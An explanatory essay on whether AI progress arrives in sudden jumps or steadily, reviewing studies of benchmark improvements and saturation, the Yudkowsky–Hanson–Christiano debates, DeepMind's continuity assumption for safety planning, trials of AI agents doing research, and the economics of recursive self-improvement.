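It is easier to measure how often unusually large improvements occur with long series of records, which AI benchmarks rarely provide. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, therefore began with speedrunning, in which people try to finish a video game as fast as possible. They used 1,731 records in 25 categories, then applied what they learned to 1,552 improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks.

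For the benchmarks, they measured improvement by the change in the logarithm of the ratio of wrong answers to right ones. On this scale, going from 98 to 99 per cent correct is about as large a step as going from 50 to 67, because each roughly halves the ratio. Improvements typically shrank according to a power law:

size of the nth improvement = size of the first × n^(−0.57)

The tenth improvement on a benchmark was about 27 per cent as large as the first. In speedrunning, the exponent was −0.93, and the tenth improvement was about 12 per cent as large as the first. So successive records usually bring smaller improvements, with no sharp break between a jump and a plateau.

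Individual improvements varied widely around this trend, with most between one-seventh and seven times the predicted size. Erdil and Sevilla estimate that about one in fifty is roughly ten times as large as other recent ones. At that rate, the benchmark with the most improvements, 13, had a 23 per cent chance of including one that large.

An improvement ten times the usual size may be much smaller than a ten-year jump. If a benchmark's record is broken every four months, such an improvement equals a little over three years of progress. It would equal ten years only if the record were broken once a year.

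The model predicted the last improvement on each benchmark with an average error of 16.9 per cent, compared with 24.0 per cent for a forecast of no change. The no-change forecast was easy to beat because the test included only cases where the score had improved. The benchmark series were also too short to show whether improvements shrink by a power law or by some faster rule. More importantly for the claim about AI, the model leaves out lasting changes in the rate of progress. In a few of the speedrunning series, slow improvement suddenly became faster, and no series appeared to have two such changes.

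If research were a blind search, with people making random attempts at a constant rate, new records would soon become very rare. A record in the top 10 per cent of attempts would take about ten tries to beat. The new record would be in about the top 5 per cent and would take about twenty, and the waiting times would keep growing exponentially. In both speedrunning and machine learning, however, Erdil and Sevilla found that the gaps between records stayed constant or lengthened slowly. People either try more often as time goes on or learn where to look.

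### Benchmarks that no longer separate the best models

Many benchmarks of language models go flat within a few years, and Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how many. They studied 60 text benchmarks and compared the best model's score with the fifth best. If s₁ and s₅ are those scores as fractions and n is the number of questions, their index is

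R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

saturation index = e^(−R²)

R is the gap between the two models divided by an estimate of the random error in that gap. When the gap is small compared with the error, the index is close to 1. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers called high or very high saturation.

On a test with 10,000 questions where the best model scores 90 per cent and the fifth best 88, the index is 0.82, which counts as highly saturated. But the formula calculates random error from the square root of the number of questions, as if the test had only 100. With all 10,000, the two-point gap is more than four times the random error and the index is practically zero. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root to keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating. When they used the full number of questions instead, the order of the benchmarks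 changed little, but only 18 per cent stayed in the same one of the study's five categories. The figure of 29 therefore depends heavily on this choice.

The index can also be high when scores are low. If the two models in the example had scored 32 and 30 per cent, it would be 0.91. The paper calls that stagnation, because the scores may be far below the maximum, but its index cannot distinguish this from clustering near the maximum. A tight cluster of models also doesn't mean that progress has stopped. If five companies had models with similar scores that all gained ten points a year, the index would be high every year.

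Benchmarks over five years old were saturated somewhat more often than those less than two years old (55 per cent against 43 per cent), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions. Akhtar and colleagues wrote that ARC-AGI had stayed unsaturated despite long use, but Claude Opus 5 has since scored 97.5 per cent on its first version.

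### The rise and fall of research ideas

*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, October 2026) counts ideas instead of scores, using the titles and abstracts of 7.18 million computer-science papers published between 1990 and 2025. A noun counted as an idea once it appeared in at least ten papers in two consecutive years. An idea died when it had fallen short of that standard for three years, but it could revive later.

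Lu and colleagues divided the record at AlexNet in 2012 and the transformer in 2017 and fitted a separate S-curve to the number of living ideas in each period. Each breakthrough raised the curve's ceiling. Towards the end of each period, though, the number of ideas fell below the ceiling instead of settling there, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. Since the arrival of large language models, the number has begun to bend downwards before reaching its new ceiling, but they say they need more years of data to be sure.

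They think that successful methods attract so many researchers that alternatives disappear. After 2017, papers concentrated on fewer topics, and AI's share of computer-science publications rose from 40 to over 55 per cent. More than half of researchers' moves between branches of the subject ended in AI.

These counts measure research activity, not the ability of AI systems. A noun can vanish from abstracts because the problem is solved or because people have a new word for it. Epoch's index of model ability rose faster after April 2024 than before, even though the number of living ideas began to bend downward in the same years.

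Each curve has six adjustable numbers, and the period from 2012 to 2017 has at most six yearly counts, so a close fit in that period means little. The results did not change when the researchers used different software to extract nouns or extracted phrases instead, and they found a similar pattern in structural biology. These checks make it less likely that their method of extracting ideas produced the decline, but they do not show that a breakthrough caused it.

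### How often jumps and plateaus occur

Jumps were not the usual way for a technology to improve in any of the counts. The trends in the AI Impacts study had about one large, clear jump per thousand years on average. At that rate, a field as old as AI would have about a 7 per cent chance of having had one. The chance may be much higher for a modern technology, because the average includes long ancient periods with few data and most of the jumps came after 1800. Smaller jumps were more common, and 53 per cent of the trends had at least one jump of ten or more years' progress. Nobody has made a comparable count for AI, because the benchmark studies did not measure improvements in years.

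The frequency of plateaus after jumps is less certain. Long stalls followed at least four of the ten largest jumps, but nobody has tracked every jump for a fixed period afterwards. Plateaus also occur without jumps. Progress in optical fibre stopped for five years from 1985, and progress in particle accelerators slowed twice, though AI Impacts found no jump of ten years in either. Stalls may therefore be no more likely after a jump than at any other time.

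None of these studies tests whether only a new class of method can end a stall. AI Impacts lists new basic designs as one possible explanation but doesn't check how many plateaus they ended, and Ott and colleagues did not record which methods produced the bursts. A first test could use their 241 burst curves. For each stall, judges would read descriptions of the method that held the record and the method that broke it, without seeing the scores, and decide whether the two belong to the same class. If many pairs did, the claim that only a new class of method can end a stall would be wrong.

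## The dispute over sudden and steady progress in AI forecasts

Forecasters draw opposite conclusions from the record of past jumps. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on their shared blog. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to produce most of the gains in AI, so one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson also expected rapid change once AI could do most people's jobs, but he thought it would come from many small improvements across many organisations. If Yudkowsky is right, people may never get to test their safety measures on a system only slightly weaker than the dangerous one.

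### AlphaGo Zero and the evidence from citations

Yudkowsky later cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his view. Without rewriting its own code, it had overtaken programs that relied on human knowledge of Go. He concluded that an AI could improve very suddenly even without a feedback loop of self-improvement.

Hanson replied that one big earthquake should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often big earthquakes happen, and that the same goes for one big advance in AI. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. But seismologists have measured thousands of earthquakes, while few people had measured the size of advances in AI, so a single large advance should count for more than Hanson allowed. However, the same method brought only a small gain in chess, which suggests that the jump in Go was so large partly because earlier Go programs were weak.

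Yudkowsky asked what could change Hanson's mind before the world ended. In 2018 Hanson proposed a test based on citations. He reasoned that big advances attract more citations than small ones, so if a few insights mattered unusually much in machine learning, its citations should be unusually unequal. Researchers had found that when they divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, most fields followed the same roughly lognormal curve, in which the logarithms of the citation counts form a bell curve. For example, if the natural logarithm had a standard deviation of 1.1, the most cited tenth of papers would get about 43 per cent of the citations and the top hundredth about 11 per cent. Hanson expected citations in machine learning to be about as unequal as in other fields, but he had not checked machine learning separately.

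Hanson himself raised a weakness of the test, which is that citations may depend on a paper's rank within its field and not on the size of its advance. Suppose the best advance is a thousand times as valuable as the typical one in one field and ten times as valuable in another. If researchers in both fields cite the best paper fifty times as often as a typical one, the two fields' citation curves look the same. Researchers also tend to cite papers that others already cite, which makes citations unequal regardless of the papers' value. One of Hanson's readers pointed out that many of the small improvements behind the first atomic bomb added nothing to its yield until they came together and produced 22 kilotons. The citation data therefore make it somewhat less likely that AI research is unusual, but they provide little evidence about how suddenly performance can rise.

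### The slightly worse version

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argued in 2018 that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. He reasoned that once many people are investing in a technology, the slightly worse version is worth money too, so somebody makes it. He and Yudkowsky argued about this at length in 2021.

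Christiano agreed that new methods often improve much faster than old ones, but he thought they usually start out worse. In the invented example below, the old method gains 10 points a year, while the new one starts at 10 points and doubles its score every year.

| Year | Old method | New method | Gain in the best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | |
| 1 | 110 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 120 | 40 | 10 |
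| 3 | 130 | 80 | 10 |
| 4 | 140 | 160 | 30 |
| 5 | 150 | 320 | 160 |

Someone who follows the new method sees it double every year from the start, but someone who looks only at each year's best result sees steady progress and then, in year 5, a gain that would have taken 16 years at the old rate.

Critics compared this with the shift from horses to cars, in which an investor in 1900 who extrapolated the progress of horse breeding would have lost a fortune. Christiano answered that many bad cars came before the good ones. The critics replied that the bad cars attracted little money, which left many easy improvements to make when investors switched. Image recognition fits the critics' account, because most researchers had abandoned convolutional networks years before AlexNet. Large language models fit Christiano's better, since each leading model followed a weaker one that people were already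 using.

Christiano allowed for exceptions, such as a project that has an enormous fixed cost and is useless until complete. His rough guess was that, measured on a logarithmic scale, big jumps account for about a tenth of the progress on problems people care about.

Christiano and Yudkowsky found few questions on which they would give different odds. One was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at about 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at 16 per cent or more. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky, but only by about two to one, and both men had expected slower progress.

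### Why uneven ideas can give smooth results

Even if ideas vary greatly in importance, several mechanisms can make progress steady. The simplest is that a system has many parts. If a hundred parts improve independently and by similar amounts, their total improvement fluctuates only a tenth as much, relative to its size, as that of a single part. When the parts depend on each other, a breakthrough in one of them achieves even less. If a job consists of ten equally long steps, making one of them ten times as fast shortens the job by only 9 per cent. How far this applies to AI is debatable. The design of a neural network is fairly uniform, but training one also involves chips, data, and software that coordinates thousands of processors.

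People also move to problems where progress is being made. When a technique starts to work, newcomers quickly use up the easy improvements, and they leave when the gains shrink. Money can move in the same way. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a gun that becomes a hundred times as useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might then jump while the value buyers get for their money hardly changes. This argument is theoretical, but nuclear weapons seem to fit it, since their explosive power per weight jumped while their cost-effectiveness did not obviously jump.

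Finally, an idea may come to someone in an afternoon, but turning it into better performance takes money, engineering and often further ideas. The transformer's advantage, for example, grew over several years as companies trained larger models.

Progress on benchmarks can also look smooth because researchers often stop improving a system once it beats the record, as Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote one of the ARC programs, points out in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to make training more stable, was a major advance, and later networks do much worse without it. Yet the paper that introduced it lowered the best ImageNet error only from 4.94 to 4.82 per cent. Greenblatt therefore warns against assuming that AI will progress as smoothly when much more money is at stake and researchers have other incentives.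 One reader replied that companies close to a major advance will also be competing for tiny improvements. But a company that wants to overtake its rivals has no reason to stop when it is barely ahead.

### Algorithms that change the order of growth

Some algorithms seem to contradict the case for steady progress. Insertion sort, which moves each item in a list back to its proper place, takes about n²/4 comparisons for n items in random order. Merge sort, which divides the list into halves, sorts each half and combines them, takes about n log₂ n. For a million items, insertion sort needs about 250 billion comparisons and merge sort about 20 million. A participant in the 2021 discussion asked why similar leaps should not happen in AI.

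Christiano thought such leaps were rare for problems of practical size, and that people usually find a fairly good algorithm quickly and then improve it slowly. The history of sorting partly supports his view. In 1945, John von Neumann wrote down merge sort and Konrad Zuse independently wrote down insertion sort, so users did not spend decades with the slow method before the fast one. The participant conceded that performance improves more smoothly than ideas arrive, because ideas need resources before they have an effect.

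Sherry and Thompson's survey gives the objection more support than Christiano did, because a minority of their algorithm families improved extremely fast. But they measured the worst case, which may be unlike the problems people solve in practice. The gain from a better algorithm also depends on the size of the problem. With ten items, merge sort saves nothing over insertion sort. The benefits of an algorithm with a better order of growth can therefore arrive over many years, as people tackle larger problems.

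### AI Impacts on general intelligence

AI Impacts also asked whether artificial general intelligence is more likely than other technologies to arrive in a jump. It started from how rarely jumps occur across technologies and looked for reasons to raise the estimate. One possible reason is that humans achieve far more than chimpanzees, although the two species separated recently in evolutionary terms. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for science or engineering. A chimpanzee-sized brain might do much better at these if evolution had selected for them, and much of human success may come from sharing knowledge through language.

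Another argument for sudden progress is that intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm that someone will discover all at once. AI Impacts answers that people have discovered many simple things without causing large jumps. It also considers the argument that a machine's uneven skills could cause a jump. For example, by the time a self-driving car is safe enough in every respect to replace a human driver, it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve suddenly. AI Impacts replies that the same should happen whenever one technology replaces another, and that people can often use a new machine's strengths before it can do the whole job.

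When AI Impacts estimated the chance of a jump in AI progress, it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress, far fewer than in its later count. It also said it would raise its estimate if recent AI had jumped substantially on a measure that people had already been trying to improve. Go programs arguably did this between 2015 and 2017. By its own standard, AI Impacts should therefore consider a jump somewhat more likely than it did then, but still not the usual outcome.

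### Google DeepMind's continuity assumption

The dispute also affects safety planning. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's approach, which relies on an assumption they call approximate continuity, that general AI ability will not make large, sudden jumps relative to computing power, data and research effort. They do not assume that ability will rise steadily over time. If AI systems did most AI research, ability could rise sharply within months, but research effort would have risen sharply too.

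This assumption lets DeepMind's researchers test safety measures on today's models and prepare for the next few increases in scale, rather than for an AI of unlimited ability. Their approach can handle sudden improvements only if they are not too large, frequent or general. A model that went from hopeless to reliable at many tasks in one step would be much harder to prepare for.

Shah and colleagues support the assumption by arguing that jumps have historically been rare and that specific arguments for a future one are weak, and by citing measurements of language models. David Owen of Epoch AI found that he could extrapolate overall scores on two broad benchmarks through a tenfold increase in training computation with an error of up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues were more accurate, predicting a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one point from models that used a twentieth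 of the computation. Scores on single tasks are less predictable, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a score rose from chance to over 90 per cent in one step. The two they describe, from GPT-3 and GPT-4, came with roughly tenfold increases in computation.

Most of this evidence comes from enlarging models within one class of method, so it is weak evidence about what happens when the method changes. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough change of paradigm would force them to rethink their approach, and that a new training technique could bring a sudden gain, though they think this unlikely. They also worry that outsiders might discover a better way of using a model that is already on sale, which would give all its users new abilities at once. The difference between Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the software around a model can affect its performance.

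The assumption is also hard to refute because nobody has a good measure of research effort. After a surprising jump in progress, someone could always say that effort must have jumped too.

### Whether AI can find new methods itself

AI companies now use their models for research, which has extended the dispute. Models that only refine existing methods may speed up progress within a class of methods and reach its limits sooner, but models that can find new classes could also shorten the stalls. Eurisko failed to find new classes of methods in mathematics, but it had far less knowledge to work with than today's models.

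Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at making research decisions. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the 2025 models. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by its models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic's figure measures the quality of single decisions and OpenAI's measures use, so neither shows that a model found a new method.

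Models do well when a program can score each attempt. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list several such successes, including agents that beat a human baseline for training a small language model quickly. To test whether agents could also handle questions without a fixed score, they took the central questions of two papers that were not yet public and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days and $3,000 for the model, plus money for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the results.

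The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired broken computing environments, although 9 of the 11 people who made a prediction about this had expected them to get stuck on errors. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas much like those of the human researchers, then dropped the most ambitious ones after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget.

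A hill-climber behaves this way when it stays near the first hill it finds. Developing a new class of method usually requires someone to keep working on an idea despite poor first results, as a few researchers did with neural networks. However, Kirgis and colleagues tested only two questions. The reviewers had answered the same questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but stronger models have come out since.

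*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested invention more directly by asking recent models to find a training technique that would match one from a human paper they had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent of its gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. By the criterion in the first section, the human technique is probably a refinement of reasoning training, so the models fell well short of matching an advance smaller than a new class. But so far the test covers only one technique, included because it had worked, and most human teams might also have failed to match it.

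On the optimistic side, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that chooses an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. One of its papers passed the first round of review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, so this shows that the system can produce an acceptable paper but not that it can make a major discovery. Kirgis and colleagues report that one of three papers from a version of the system scored high enough to pass in such a trial.

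Mathematics may provide a stronger example. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Research*, a news aggregator, the mathematician Gil Kalai says that papers OpenAI released in November 2026 include a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. The number of steps such an algorithm takes does not depend on how large the numbers in the problem are. If the result holds up and a model found it, AI has already produced an algorithm of the kind that Christiano's critic had in mind, though it may or may not outperform existing solvers in practice.

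### How strong the feedback is

Even modest improvements could add up if each one made the next easier to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strong this feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues start with a 1 per cent gain in training efficiency, which corresponds to about 0.065 points on Epoch's index of capabilities. If each point made AI research 15 per cent more productive, that gain would add about 1 per cent to research effort. They assume that 1 per cent more effort eventually brings 1 per cent more efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year. Each gain in efficiency would then lead to another of about the same size, so the loop would sustain itself.

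Their estimate of the actual effect is about 9 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold increase in productivity, which is about what sixteen successive increases of 9 per cent would produce. Feedback of this strength speeds up research but dies away. A 1 per cent gain leads to another 0.6 per cent, then 0.3, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 per cent.

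The conclusion depends on uncertain estimates. Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, which would make the true figure lower than 9 per cent. But Cunningham and colleagues also mention Anson Ho's estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. At that rate, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the feedback would already be strong enough. They also expect the effect of each point to rise as models improve.

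Cunningham and colleagues offer a new explanation for jumps followed by plateaus, which they call growth spurts. Suppose training has two parts that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part a hundred times cheaper almost halves the total cost. Making it a hundred times cheaper again saves only about 1 per cent more, because nearly all the remaining cost is in the other part. Progress then stalls until somebody improves the other part too. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a model run faster, and less in designing new kinds of network. If so, AI research could stall at the point where it most needs a new class of method.

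Hardware could also limit new methods. If their benefits appear only in larger training runs, as the transformer's largely did, an automated researcher might discover an excellent method years before anyone had the computers to benefit from it.

### Predictions that separate the positions

People often call the two views continuous and discontinuous, but smooth progress is not always predictable. A staircase with equal steps is easy to extrapolate, while an S-curve is smooth but where it levels off may be hard to predict. The two sides disagree more clearly about competitors, earlier versions and the causes of a sudden rise.

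| Position | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | One project gets far ahead through a few insights, without a nearly equal system before it |
| Hanson | Many organisations stay close together, and large advances make up no more of the progress in AI than in other fields |
| Christiano | Slightly weaker systems are already transforming the economy before the most powerful one arrives |
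| Shah and colleagues | Any sudden rise in general ability comes with a sudden rise in computing, data or research effort |
| Cunningham and colleagues, on growth spurts | Progress surges on the parts of research that AI can improve, then slows because of the parts it cannot |

Christiano made the unusually precise prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Nothing close to either doubling has happened yet.

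The leading companies have stayed fairly close so far. Claude Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's index equals about half a year of progress, as Hanson and Christiano would expect. But this is weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because the leap he fears could follow a long period of steady progress. A growth spurt would be easier to recognise, because companies would report that AI was making one part of their research much cheaper while the cost of training a model of a given ability hardly fell.
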